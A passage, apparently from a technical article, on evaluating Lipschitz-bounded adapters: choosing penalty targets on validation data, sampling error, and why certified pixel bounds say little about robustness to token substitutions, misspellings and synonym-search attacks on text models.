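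Such a plot needs more than one value of the bound. In the CondLR experiments, the best limit changed with the degree of compression. If the constraint is a penalty, both its strength and its target need to be varied. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains the trade-off for networks that convert an input into a vector and compare it with examples of each class. As with the certified radius, lowering the Lipschitz constant of this conversion strengthens the guarantee only if the distances between the vectors do not shrink by the same factor.

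Separately from the target, a higher penalty weight produces fewer violations but gives the classification loss less influence, which can lower clean accuracy. The researchers should choose the target and the weight on validation data and keep the test images for the final comparison. They should also measure the adapters' norms after training, because a penalised adapter may exceed its target and a capped one may stay far below its limit.

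Sampling error matters when the differences are small. With 2,000 test images and an accuracy of 45 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. Several training runs are also necessary, because testing one adapter on more images does not show how much the result varies with the starting point.

### Why image bounds say little about words

A bound on small pixel changes does not transfer easily to text. An attacker can change every pixel slightly, and the image will look almost the same to a person. Replacing one token with another moves the model's input from one fixed vector to another, with no smaller changes in between.

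These steps can be large. Two perpendicular token vectors of length 64 are about 90.5 apart, so even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin would have to exceed 128 to guarantee that the prediction does not change.

Euclidean distance may also rank changes differently from a human reader. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but can reverse its meaning, and the model's answer should then change. Paraphrasing a sentence may change almost every token while preserving its meaning. A model that reacted little to either change would be stable, but it would follow the negated instruction incorrectly.

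A misspelling can split one token into several, and deleting a word shifts every later token. The original and altered texts then have different numbers of vectors, so the Euclidean distance between them is undefined without a rule for aligning them. A certificate for a fixed-length input does not cover such changes.

Some adversarial training for language models perturbs the token embeddings directly, so that it can use gradients. The perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any real text, so a model that resists them may still fail on words an attacker can type. A real word substitution may also move an embedding far outside the region used in training.

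A text attack should search over permitted edits. For example, if an attacker can change five words and each has ten acceptable synonyms, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, possible versions, including the original. Checking all of them would show whether any of these substitutions causes an error. Longer texts require a guided search, which can find errors but can't prove that none exist. A bounded adapter should be judged by whether this search succeeds less often against it than against an unconstrained adapter with the same clean accuracy.
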